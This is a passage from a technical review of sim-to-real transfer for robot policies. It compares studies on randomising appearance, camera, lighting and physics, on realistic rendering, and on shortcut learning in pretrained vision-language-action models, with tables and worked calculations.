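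Jin and colleagues attribute the gain to the policy paying more attention to the task's objects when nothing else stays constant. Part of the gain may also come from the number of variants. 100 demonstrations show at most 100 backgrounds if the background is chosen once per demonstration, but roughly 8,500 to 31,000, depending on the length of the task, if it changes at every step. Tobin and colleagues found that their network became much less accurate when it trained on fewer than 1,000 textures. If the gain comes from the number of variants, generating more demonstrations, each with its own fixed background, would work as well.

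The result also suggests that a background that changes from frame to frame is not harmful in itself, at least with a single fixed camera. RoboEngine's changing backgrounds may therefore not be why Augmentron did better. The result does not cover moving wrist cameras or policies that compare several successive images, which could detect the flicker.

### Studies that rank the factors differently

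Changes in lighting mattered far more than changes to the camera in a humanoid robot's walking tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLK*, scanned a laboratory and an apartment with a phone, rebuilt them as detailed 3D models, and generated walking and carrying movements inside them. They rendered the view from the robot's head camera and used the results to train a policy based on π0.5. They then tested walking in the simulated laboratory while disturbing both the lighting and the camera.

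| What varied in training | Success at walking tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Camera only | 48% |
| Lighting only | 87% |
| Both | 90% |

The tests took place in simulation, so they show robustness to simulated disturbances but are only indirect evidence about the real robot. The task also tolerates small camera errors, because a walk to an object counts as successful if the robot stops within half a metre of it. The camera variation in training was at most 2 cm and 3 degrees, and a 3-degree error misplaces an object 3 metres away by only about 16 cm. Grasping a bottle leaves much less room for error.

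The appearance of surfaces can also have a large effect. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) reports success rates of 81% to 86% on the stages of opening a door when training varied both surface textures and lighting. Without lighting variation, performance fell by 15% to 30%, with the largest drop on the longest task, pulling open doors with lever handles. When training varied neither and every object was the same reflective grey, the rates were 5% to 20%. The comparison did not include camera position or any factor that changes the robot's movements, so it does not show whether appearance matters more than geometry.

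*ExoGS* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared the two on a real arm. A person demonstrated each task by moving a jointed frame with the same geometry as the robot. Software rebuilt the robot, the objects and the room as 3D models that the researchers could replay and alter. From 60 demonstrations of putting an object in a box and closing the lid, they made three training sets, each ten times the original size. One varied the camera's viewpoint, one varied backgrounds, lighting and colours, and one varied the objects' positions and orientations.

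The set with varied appearance gave the largest improvement, followed by the one with varied viewpoints. Varying the objects' positions hardly helped, although spatial factors like this one came first in Jin and colleagues' comparison. The researchers explain that the demonstrations already had objects across a 40 by 50 cm workspace, while the rendered colours and lighting still differed from the real ones. Another possible reason is that the copies with shifted objects taught slightly wrong actions. The researchers describe the variations as a way to reuse the recorded movements, so the program may not have recomputed the reach after shifting an object.

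### Variation fills gaps in the data

The explanation in *ExoGS* could account for much of the disagreement. On this view, varying a factor helps when the unvaried data lack conditions that the robot will meet, and does little when they already contain them. The walking results fit this explanation. The robot's head camera had already recorded the rooms from many positions as the robot moved, so shifting it by another 2 cm added little, but the phone scans recorded each room only in the light on the day of the scan.

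Wang (2025), in *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*, tests this most directly, by evaluating each training variation under each kind of change at deployment. The study uses six simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and threading a needle, and generates training data from a few human demonstrations with MimicGen's method. Camera positions came from 100 points spread over part of a sphere around the robot. Lighting colour and table height also varied, and the tabletop had 17 possible textures. Another training set used five different robot arms. Each success rate is an average over the six tasks, with 300 attempts in total.

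| What varied in training | New camera position | New lighting | New table texture | New table height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 56% | 12% | 50% |
| Camera position | 77% | 28% | 8% | 17% |
| Lighting | 24% | 76% | 16% | 53% |
| Table texture | 28% | 45% | 75% | 39% |
| Table height | 16% | 63% | 18% | 73% |
| Robot arm | 30% | 52% | 20% | 56% |

Varying each factor in training greatly helped policies handle changes in that factor, recovering almost all of the lost performance. Policies trained with the matching variation succeeded 73% to 77% of the time, close to the 77% that policies trained without variation achieved under ordinary conditions.

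Varying one factor in training helped very little against changes in the others. The table gives little support for Wang's conclusion that the factors reinforce each other. When the camera, lighting, texture and height policies were tested on a factor other than the one varied in training, success fell in seven of the twelve combinations and rose by at most seven points in the other five. With 300 attempts, differences of that size could be due to chance.

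The policies trained with varied camera viewpoints lost the most. Under new lighting, they succeeded only half as often as policies trained without variation, and at new table heights only a third as often. This is possibly because the 100 widely spread viewpoints left few or no demonstrations from the camera's ordinary position, which the lighting and height tests presumably used. The policies would then face an unfamiliar viewpoint as well as the intended change. This risk comes from varying a factor that will stay fixed where the robot is used, and is separate from the problem of varying a useful factor too widely.

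The ranking of factors therefore depends on the test. Table texture mattered most here and lighting least, judged by how much each hurt a policy trained without variation. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, background mattered less than both geometric factors. The gap-filling explanation fits that result only if the real table and camera differed slightly from the simulated ones, or if the movements in 100 demonstrations were too uniform. Both are plausible, but neither has been measured.

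Wang also tried the approach on a real low-cost arm. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator grasped a cube 28% of the time. The rate was 44% when the simulator varied camera position, lighting, cube colour and table height. Wang does not give the number of attempts, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the four factors.

### Assembly without real data

Varying appearance and geometry does not cover variation in contact physics. In *ExoGS*, image variation hardly helped a robot unscrew a bottle cap, because most failures came from slipping and jamming. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a robot entirely in simulation for three other tasks that depend on contact: putting a peg in a hole, screwing a leg into a table, and fitting a drawer into a cabinet.

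They trained expert policies with reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations, and gave these policies the exact position of every object from the simulator. Each training attempt began from a randomly chosen situation. The gripper might be far from the object, touching it or already holding it, or the object might be almost in place. They then recorded 80,000 expert runs with rendered camera images and trained a policy to imitate the experts from the images alone.

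They varied the lighting, backgrounds, textures, camera positions, and the appearance of the robot and objects. They also measured the real arm's joint friction and delays, which reduced the simulator's error in predicting joint angles from about 7 degrees to under 2. Then they varied physical settings, namely the friction, mass and controller settings, around realistic values.

| Policy and test | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
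|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with exact positions, simulated | 95.0% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Policy with camera images, simulated | 55.5% | 43.7% | 84.0% |
| Policy with camera images, real | 85.4% | 56.4% | 15.4% |
| Behavioural cloning from 100 real demonstrations, real | 2.4% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

On the real robot, the policy trained in simulation succeeded in 35 of 41 attempts at the first task, 31 of 55 at the second and 8 of 52 at the third. The comparison with behavioural cloning is tilted towards simulation, because 100 demonstrations are very few for objects that can start almost anywhere. Still, the first two tasks require precise contact, and the policy's training on them used no real images.

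Much of the success came from retrying. Only 9 of the 41 peg attempts succeeded with a single grasp, and in most of the others the robot dropped or misplaced the peg and recovered. The varied starting situations probably made these recoveries possible, since the experts had practised from states that a smooth demonstration would never contain. Starting training from a narrower range of grasps made the table-leg task slower to learn and lowered the final success rate.

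The clearest failure was the drawer task, where the camera policy succeeded in 84% of simulated attempts but only 15% of real ones (Wilson interval 8% to 28%). The visual variation was enough for the other two tasks, so appearance is unlikely to be the main cause. The expert had learned to flip the drawer over and push it into the cabinet without holding it firmly, and Yin and colleagues found that small remaining errors in the simulated arm control were enough to spoil the flip. Similarly, small differences between simulated and real contact often made the real robot fail when it tried to turn the peg by pressing it against the back of the hole.

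Reinforcement learning finds whatever works in the simulator, including movements that depend on details the simulator gets wrong. Yin and colleagues say they varied the physics modestly compared with other work. Wider variation might have made the flip unreliable in training too and led the expert to grip more firmly, but they did not test this.

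## How much to vary, and realism as the alternative

Engineers can respond to the gap between a simulator and the real world by varying the simulator so widely that real conditions fall within its range, or by making the training data resemble the place where the robot will work and varying it little. Wide variation requires little knowledge of that place but gives the policy more to learn. Realistic data gives the policy less to learn, but someone has to photograph or measure the place first.

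Wide variation is the older idea. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, describes 1995 experiments in which Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors. In 1997, Jakobi argued that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" a simulation is, as long as the controller works reliably in it.

### Widening the ranges during training

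In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI applied the idea on a very large scale. They used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a policy to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered robot hand. A separate network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. They varied friction, gravity, object sizes, motor delays and sensor noise in simulation for the policy, and lighting, materials and camera positions for the vision network.

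In an earlier project, the group had spent months tuning the ranges by hand. Automatic domain randomisation adjusts them during training instead. Each property $i$ takes a random value between a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$. For the policy, both limits start at the value measured on the real robot, so training begins in a single environment. The program then repeats three steps.

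1. It picks one property and one of its limits, sets the property to that limit, and draws all the others from their current ranges.
2. It runs the policy there and records the number of successes.
3. After enough runs at that limit, it averages the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the limit inwards.

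Suppose friction varies between 0.9 and 1.1 times its measured value. If the policy does well at 1.1, the upper limit might move to 1.12, and if it struggles at 0.9, the lower limit might move to 0.92. Each range widens only as the policy learns to handle its extremes.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall width of $d$ ranges by

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\big).$$

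Doubling every range raises $\mathcal{H}$ by 0.69. They compared different range widths on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to a series of random orientations until it drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50 successes. Each average below comes from 500 simulated trials, with variation chosen by hand, or from 10 real trials.

| Training | Width $\mathcal{H}$ | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
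|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, very large | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the hand-chosen ranges and the "large" automatic ones, because those two policies both trained for nearly 14 days with the same settings. The automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide on average. The policies did about equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes and the other 2.7. In the other rows, width and training time rise together, because the small, medium and large versions are snapshots of a single run, and the two even larger versions trained for longer on more computers.

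The vision network gives simpler evidence for variation. Without variation, its average error in estimating the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, about what random guessing would give. With variation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

Wide ranges required a lot of training, however. The cube policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at their final widths, policies with wider ranges took longer to learn. They suspect that on a hard enough task, a policy that starts with very wide ranges would never learn, because it would almost never succeed and so receive almost no reward.

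### When wide variation should transfer

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which this approach is guaranteed to work. They model the simulator as a set of possible worlds, one for each combination of friction, mass and so on, and measure the loss in the real world $\mathcal{M}^*$ as

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^*_{\mathcal{M}^*}-V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}.$$

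$V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over a task of $H$ steps, and $V^*_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is the most that any policy could expect. The theory makes four main assumptions:

- The real world is one of the simulated worlds.
- The robot can get from any situation to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, which means that it can undo its mistakes. A robot that can shatter a mug does not meet this condition.
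- The policy has memory, so it can work out from earlier steps which world it is in.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average reward across all the worlds.

Suppose the real world is one of $M$ candidate worlds, and some policy loses at most $C$ in each of them. The policy with the lowest average loss then loses at most $C$ on average, or $MC$ in total. In the worst case, all of that loss falls on the real world, so the guarantee weakens as more candidate worlds are added.

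Chen and colleagues then constructed a policy with a small loss in every world, which gives a bound on the gap of

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

up to a constant factor. The loss grows more slowly than the length of the task, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. Doubling the number of worlds makes the bound about 2.8 times as large. They also proved that every policy has a gap of at least about $\sqrt{DMH}$ in some cases, so part of the cost of width is unavoidable.

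Real properties such as friction vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible worlds. The main term of the bound is then divided by the probability that a randomly drawn world is close to the real one. With five properties, doubling every range divides that probability by 32 if the real values stay well inside the ranges, which makes the term at least 32 times as large.

These are worst-case bounds for reinforcement learning with perfect training, so they do not predict the loss of any particular robot. Many imitation policies also see only the current image. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy without memory cannot identify which world it is in, and its loss can grow in proportion to task length.

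### Randomised physics and caution

Changing the friction coefficient, unlike changing the wall colour, may change the correct movement. When physics varies, a policy that cannot infer which conditions it is operating in has to use movements that work tolerably in all of them, and these can be slower or weaker than the real robot needs.

For example, suppose a robot can carry a mug quickly, which works only if the friction between gripper and mug is at least 0.35, or slowly, which always works. A quick delivery earns a reward of 1, a slow one earns 0.7, and a dropped mug earns 0. The real friction is 0.5. If training varies friction between 0.4 and 0.6, carrying quickly always succeeds, so the policy learns to carry quickly. If training varies friction uniformly between 0.1 and 0.9, carrying quickly succeeds 69% of the time and earns 0.69 on average, so the policy learns to carry slowly.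 It then earns 0.7 on the real robot instead of 1, even though the training range includes the real friction.

With memory, the policy could lift the mug slightly, detect whether it slips, and then choose its speed. If the check did not reduce the reward, the policy would earn 0.91 on average over the wide range and the full reward of 1 in the real world. Akkaya and colleagues relied on such adaptation. They proposed that a network with memory learns to adjust its behaviour while it acts once the training worlds are too varied for it to memorise a solution for each.

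Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained policies with three learning algorithms under five ranges of randomised physics. The narrowest range multiplied masses by 0.85 to 1.15 and the widest by 0.5 to 1.8, with similar changes to friction, damping, motor strength and limb length. They then tested the policies in simulations with physics close to normal and in others further from normal.

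Wider variation in training was often no better than narrower variation, and sometimes worse. In the worlds with shifted physics, policies whose training ranges covered the test conditions did not consistently beat policies with narrower ranges. On one task, spinning an object with a finger, narrow variation did well although every test world lay outside its range. Hamed and colleagues conclude that wider variation covers more conditions but makes learning harder and leaves less training on each one. All tests were in simulation, and the comparison used the best of several training runs for each method.

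Muratore and colleagues advise matching the amount of noise to the precision of the robot's measurements. Noise far below that precision has no effect, while too much noise stops the policy from learning.

### Two cases where more variation stopped helping

Visual variation can also be too wide. In *Real2Render2Real*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that success dropped after they varied only backgrounds and tabletops. Their method starts with a phone scan of an object and one video of a person doing the task. It then renders images of a robot doing the same task with the object in many positions, and computes the matching movements. The standard version varies the lighting, moves the camera by up to 2 cm and 5 degrees, and uses a small set of backgrounds.

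For one task, putting a mug on a coffee maker, they also rendered a version with many more backgrounds and varied tabletop textures. For each version, they used 1,000 demonstrations to train π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model, and to train Diffusion Policy from scratch. With the extra variation, success on the real robot fell from 73.3% to 35.3% for π0-FAST and from 53.3% to 33.3% for Diffusion Policy.

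Each figure comes from 15 attempts, but no whole number of successes gives 35.3%, since five would be 33.3% and six would be 40%. The paper's main results also list 80.0% rather than 73.3% for what appears to be the same π0-FAST policy with standard variation. If 35.3% means five successes, the two kinds of policy together succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts with standard variation and 10 of 30 with more. The Wilson intervals are 46% to 78% and 19% to 51%, so the harm is likely but its size is very uncertain.

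The extra variation left the demonstrations valid, because the correct reach doesn't depend on the wallpaper. It might also have helped in unfamiliar rooms, but the comparison includes no separate test of that.

In *AffordSim*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied object positions, which do change the correct movement, so their simulator plans a new grasp for each position. They trained policies to put a banana on a plate, with the objects placed at random in areas of different sizes, then tested them on a real arm with the objects in a 10 cm area. They kept the density of demonstrations constant, so the larger areas had more demonstrations. The table shows successes out of 10 attempts for π0.5, and out of 40 for four kinds of policy combined.

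| Width of training area | Demonstrations | π0.5 | Four policies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 300 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 40 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 40 |
| 15 cm | 675 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 40 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 40 |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 4 of 10 | 11 of 40 |

The decrease at 30 cm is a difference of only one attempt, so the results fit a plateau as well as a decline. Training on a wider area than the robot would encounter did seem to help up to 20 cm, possibly because the simulated and real cameras never match exactly, so a banana near the edge of the real area may look slightly outside it to the policy. The extra demonstrations may also have helped, since the experiment changed the width and the amount of data together.

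At 30 cm, only a ninth of the demonstrations lie inside the area where the robot works. If training length did not grow with the data, the policy was trained less on that area than when the demonstrations covered smaller areas.

### Making simulated images look real

*RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulator's movements but replaces its images. A planning program performs a task in simulation and records the depth of every point in each camera view. A video generator, fine-tuned on about 130,000 clips of real robots, turns the depth recording, pictures of the simulated robot arm and a written description of the scene into realistic video. The simulator's geometry fixes where the objects and arm appear, so the planned actions should still be correct.

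The researchers trained π0.5 on three versions of the same demonstrations: the simulator's own images, the same images with random textures and lighting, and the generated videos. They ran each policy 10 times per task on real robots in an ordinary office. None of the policies had been trained on real data for these tasks.

| Task | Plain simulation | Random textures and lighting | RoboRender |
|---|---|---|---|
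| Moving a mug | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Moving a bowl | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Moving an apple | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Moving an egg | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Opening a fridge | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Opening a drawer | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Driving to a table and picking up a radio | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Putting the green one of three markers in a bowl | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| All 80 attempts | 10% | 20% | 71% |

The Wilson intervals for the last two totals are 13% to 30% and 61% to 80%, so the advantage is clear, but realism accounts for only part of it. In the first four tasks, the real table held irrelevant objects. The researchers had added such objects to the generated videos but not to the other two training sets. When they cleared the table, average success on these tasks was 48% with plain simulation, 70% with random textures and lighting, and 80% with RoboRender. RoboRender's lead over random textures and lighting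 shrank from 35 points to 10, so most of the original gap came from training with clutter.

The results on opening the fridge and the drawer are better evidence for realism. A handle often has the same colour and texture as the door around it, so the policy has to find it from fine details such as edges and shadows. Random textures and lighting gave no successes on these tasks.

Realistic images also had to be accurate. Huang and colleagues produced training data for the same two tasks with two other video generators, whose images were often inconsistent between camera views. The robot never succeeded when trained on data from one generator. When trained on data from the other, it opened the drawer in 30% of attempts and never opened the fridge.

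RoboRender varied its training data widely, contrary to the advice to vary little. All three training sets varied object size, table height, and the positions of the robot and camera, and the generated videos also showed a wide range of rooms and materials. In another experiment, the researchers used only half of the simulated movements and changed the number of videos generated from each. On the two opening tasks, average success was 0% with one video per movement, 45% with an average of 1.5, and 65% with two. On the pick-and-place tasks, it rose from 48% with one video to 58% with two, and a third added nothing. The policy therefore needed variety as well as realistic images.

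In *AffordSim*, Li and colleagues built a 3D model of the real workspace from 10 to 20 photographs and used it as the training background. Across the same four kinds of policy, the banana task succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts with this background, compared with 10 for random textures and 7 for an unvaried background. With so few attempts, these results don't show that the reconstructed background works better than random textures.

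The most direct way to make the data resemble the target is to include some real demonstrations. Yu and colleagues added 150 of them to their 1,000 rendered ones for the mug task. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 86.7% of 15 attempts when trained on both, compared with 53.3% when trained on the rendered data alone and 40.0% on the real data alone. For π0-FAST, the mixture did no better than either source alone.

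### How much rendering quality is worth

Jin and colleagues changed the quality of the simulator's images while varying all five factors from their comparison on real robots. The low setting used ordinary rendering. The medium setting used ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through the scene. The high setting followed more and longer paths and removed the graininess that ray tracing leaves. In a separate test, they kept the high-quality images but made the physics unrealistic, with almost no friction and about 1/200 of normal gravity. The averages below come from the published counts for 1,560 real attempts per row and weight the five tasks equally.

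| Simulator setting | Average real success |
|---|---|
| Low image quality | 15% |
| Medium image quality | 30% |
| High image quality | 38% |
| High image quality, absurd physics | 30% |

Jin and colleagues call the improvement beyond the medium setting marginal. By the counts, success still rose by about eight percentage points, though this was less than the gain from the first step. Nearly half of the rise comes from putting a cup on a coaster, where success went from 23% to 41%. The other four tasks gained between 3 and 9 points.

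The results also suggest that neither approach replaces the other. Policies averaged 7% with no variation, apparently with the high-quality images, 15% with full variation and low-quality images, and 38% with full variation and high-quality images.

The absurd physics did surprisingly little harm. Success fell only from 63% to 59% at stacking bowls, but from 12% to 3% at hitting a block with a hammer and from 24% to 12% at picking up two bottles. A likely reason is that an imitation policy copies planned movements, so false physics affects it only through how the objects behave in the recordings. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection, as Yin and colleagues' drawer task showed.

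### Why too much variation might hurt

The fall in success in *Real2Render2Real* has at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

The variation may have removed information that the action depends on, as random hues do when the robot has to pick the red ball. A busy tabletop texture could also hide the edge of the mug. Huang and colleagues' results show how much missing information can reduce success. They trained policies on depth alone, which avoids the mismatch in colours and textures but leaves the policy unable to tell a green marker from a red one. These policies succeeded in 10% to 30% of attempts on three sets of tasks, compared with 68% to 70% for RoboRender. Errors in estimating depth from the real cameras may explain part of that gap.

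Another possibility is that the network was too small, or that too few of its weights were trainable. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST by training only a small set of added weights, which they suspect limited what the model gained from mixing real and rendered data. This cannot fully explain the harm from extra textures, because Diffusion Policy, whose weights were all trainable, also did worse.

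The third explanation is that training was too short. Each kind of policy trained for a fixed number of steps, 30,000 for π0-FAST and 100,000 for Diffusion Policy, no matter how varied the images were. Akkaya and colleagues found that wider ranges take longer to learn. In the Augmentron experiment, a larger share of edited images lowered success, and longer training recovered part of the loss. Too little training therefore seems the most likely cause, but nobody has tested this on the mug task.

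A direct test would train policies on both versions of the data, with two network sizes and several training lengths. Researchers would then measure how far each policy's predicted actions are from the correct ones in varied scenes outside its training data.

- If training was too short, the error would keep falling with more steps.
- If the network was too small, the error would level off, and a larger network would lower it.
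- If the images lacked information, the error would level off at about the same value for every network size, and only a change to the images, such as a second camera or milder textures, would lower it.

These measurements need no robot, but small prediction errors do not guarantee success, because of drift. The researchers would still have to confirm the result with far more than 15 real attempts. By the same kind of calculation as Gao and colleagues', showing that a remedy had raised the true success rate from 35% to 55% would take about 95 attempts with each policy.

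## Shortcuts in large pretrained robot models

Pretraining a model on recordings from many rooms, cameras and objects can make augmentation unnecessary, but so far only for some kinds of change. Recent pretrained models often cope with new lighting and surfaces, but they still fail when the camera moves or the arm starts from an unfamiliar position. In the Augmentron experiments, the π0.5 policy's success rate also fell by more than half when researchers added irrelevant objects. One reason is that irrelevant features can correlate with the robot's actions even in a very large dataset.

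### When the laboratory predicts the task

Suppose a dataset combines recordings from two laboratories. Every "open the drawer" demonstration comes from laboratory A, which has white walls, and every "pick up the mug" demonstration comes from laboratory B, which has brick walls. Both rooms contain a drawer and a mug. A policy can fit this data by using either the instruction or the walls to choose the task. Both rules give the recorded actions, so they have the same loss, and more recordings of the same kind will not change that. If someone in laboratory B asks the robot to open the drawer, a policy that relies on the walls will pick up the mug.

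The walls are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the action in the training data but not in general. In 2019, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described how an imitation-learned policy can match a demonstrator's actions without identifying what caused them, and called this problem causal confusion. The car that keeps braking because it has just braked is an example. Their work predates today's large robot models, but the same behavioural cloning loss still rewards matching the recorded action, whatever the policy bases its prediction on.

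Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that networks tend to rely on whichever feature differs most between the groups of recordings. A small calculation shows why. Suppose laboratory A records only the drawer task and laboratory B only the mug task, and a model outputs a weighted sum of two numbers, one for the walls and one for the instruction. The wall number is 5 in A and −5 in B. The instruction number and the correct output are both 1 for the drawer and −1 for the mug. If both weights start at zero, training changes each in proportion to the size of its input, and they end at 5/26 for the walls and 1/26 for the instruction. In laboratory B, the instruction "open the drawer" then gives −25/26 + 1/26, or about −0.92, so the model picks up the mug.

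Real policies are more complicated, but the large robot dataset that Xing and colleagues studied does have this imbalance. Its images differ more between laboratories than its instructions do.

### Which changes break pretrained models

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on simulated tasks while changing one factor at a time. They moved the camera, changed the arm's starting pose, blurred or fogged the images, added objects or moved the target, altered the lighting, reworded the instruction, and replaced the background textures. They then retrained one model, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, on varied data.

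The first column of numbers below is calculated from the published results for all ten models. The other two show the retrained model's success on the final benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks.

| Change | Average loss, ten models | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 points | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 points | 21.7% | 30.3% |
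| Image noise | 40 points | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 30 points | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Lighting | 30 points | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 points | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | 23 points | 91.0% | 93.9% |

The averages hide large differences between models. With new backgrounds, one model lost 3 points and another lost 65. A wrist camera helped when the external camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera lost 37 points, less than half the drop mentioned earlier for a model with only an external camera.

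The models tolerated reworded instructions, but mostly not because they understood them. As in the LIBERO-Object tests described earlier, the arm usually went for the original object when Fei and colleagues asked for a different one. In these tasks the scene predicts the action, as the walls do in the two-laboratory example.

In tests of OpenVLA-OFT, combining two changes consistently lowered success more than it would have if their effects were independent. For example, if each change alone left a model with 80% of its usual success, independent effects would leave 64% when both occurred.

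The retraining data came from replaying recorded actions in altered scenes and keeping the more than 20,000 attempts that succeeded, which amounts to augmentation with a success check. This worked very well for the external camera, because the recorded action stays correct when only that camera moves. But the training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only 5 degrees, so the 92.8% result may overstate how well the model would handle a very different camera position.

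The data contained no varied starting poses, and success from new poses rose by only 9 points. New starting poses usually require new actions, as drift does. The layout changes in training also only added objects, because the automatically generated movements for displaced targets were unreliable.

### A newer model against a small one

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy that they trained from scratch. Their simulated benchmark has 28 tasks for one or two arms and 19 kinds of change. Both models learned from 100 unvaried demonstrations per task, and each result for a task and change comes from 200 attempts.

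Changes to the scene's appearance lowered ACT's success rate by an average of about 29 percentage points on both one-armed and two-armed tasks, and π0.5's by 8 and 10 points, respectively. Pretraining and a larger image network probably explain much of this difference. π0.5's success rate also had less room to fall, since without any changes it succeeded in only 21.2% of one-armed and 12.6% of two-armed attempts, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT. But the average drops include only tasks on which a model succeeded at least 10% of the time. Other figures in the paper suggest that π0.5 started at about 38% on the two-armed tasks included in the average, so a 10-point drop would be about a quarter of its success rate. ACT's 29-point drop would be a larger share whatever its starting rate.

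Pretraining did not give the same protection against moved objects. Randomizing the objects' starting positions caused a relative drop in success on two-armed tasks of 51.4% for π0.5 and 40.9% for ACT. Replacing the instruction with random words barely affected ACT, which suggests that it did not use the instruction. The two models also differed in size and training settings, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

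### Why a million recordings can still contain shortcuts

Xing and colleagues examined 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings that many developers use for pretraining. Different groups collected these sub-datasets separately. Of 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset. Most sub-datasets had fewer than ten tasks, and images from different sub-datasets hardly overlapped.

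The researchers argue that both variety within each sub-dataset and overlap between them reduce shortcuts. They measure the link between a relevant feature $u$, such as the task, and an irrelevant one $v$, such as the background, by

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}.$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied a feature is. Four equally common backgrounds have an entropy of 2 bits. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits learned about one feature by knowing the other. $\bar I$ is 0 if the background and the task are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

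For two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks or backgrounds, and in which task and background are independent within each, the formula becomes

$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of tasks and backgrounds in both. With one task and one wall per laboratory, $C$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1. If each laboratory instead records four tasks against four backgrounds in every combination, $C$ is 8 and $\bar I$ falls to a third. But the background still identifies the laboratory, and so rules out half of the eight tasks. The information it reveals is still one bit, which is now a smaller share of a larger total.

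Overlap between the laboratories' tasks reduces the information itself. Suppose both laboratories also record "wipe the table", which makes up half of each one's demonstrations. The walls then carry no information about half of the data, and $\bar I$ falls from 1 to 0.4. If both laboratories record every task equally often, it falls to 0.

The paper also gives an upper bound on $\bar I$ for overlapping sub-datasets, but the bound is wrong in some cases. It is 0 whenever both laboratories record the same tasks and backgrounds, even if the proportions differ. For example, if 90% of demonstrations in laboratory A open the drawer and 90% have white walls, while both shares are 10% in laboratory B, the bound is 0 but $\bar I$ is about 0.32. Shared tasks remove a shortcut completely only if the proportions also match.

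### Testing the explanation

Xing and colleagues trained policies on pairs of simulated sub-datasets. In each pair, one showed the target object in certain places from certain camera angles, and the other showed it in different places from different angles. They then tested the policies with the angles swapped. Policies that relied on the viewpoint went to the wrong place.

Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced this behaviour in all three models tested. One of them, π0, is the predecessor of π0.5 and had already undergone large-scale pretraining. Policies usually stopped following the viewpoint before they became good at the task.

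More variety also caused harm in one experiment. Giving each of the ten tasks its own camera angle raised the number of angles from two to ten, but each angle now identified a single task, and one model's success in unfamiliar combinations fell to zero. Augmentation can create the same problem, for example if engineers generate marble tables only for the drawer task. New backgrounds break a shortcut only if engineers assign them independently of the task.

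The researchers fine-tuned π0 on two tasks on a real arm, using 20 demonstrations of each. They recorded each task with a different camera. When they swapped the cameras, the policy succeeded in 20% of attempts. People who watched videos of the attempts rated its reliance on the shortcut at 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Adding demonstrations of a third task recorded by both cameras raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to 0. Using an image generator to redraw each recording from the other camera's viewpoint raised success to 55% and lowered the score to 0.15, without any new demonstrations. With 10 attempts in each of two swapped conditions, the Wilson intervals for success are 8% to 42% for the original policy, 53% to 89% with the third task and 34% to 74% with the generated views, so only the third task clearly improved success.

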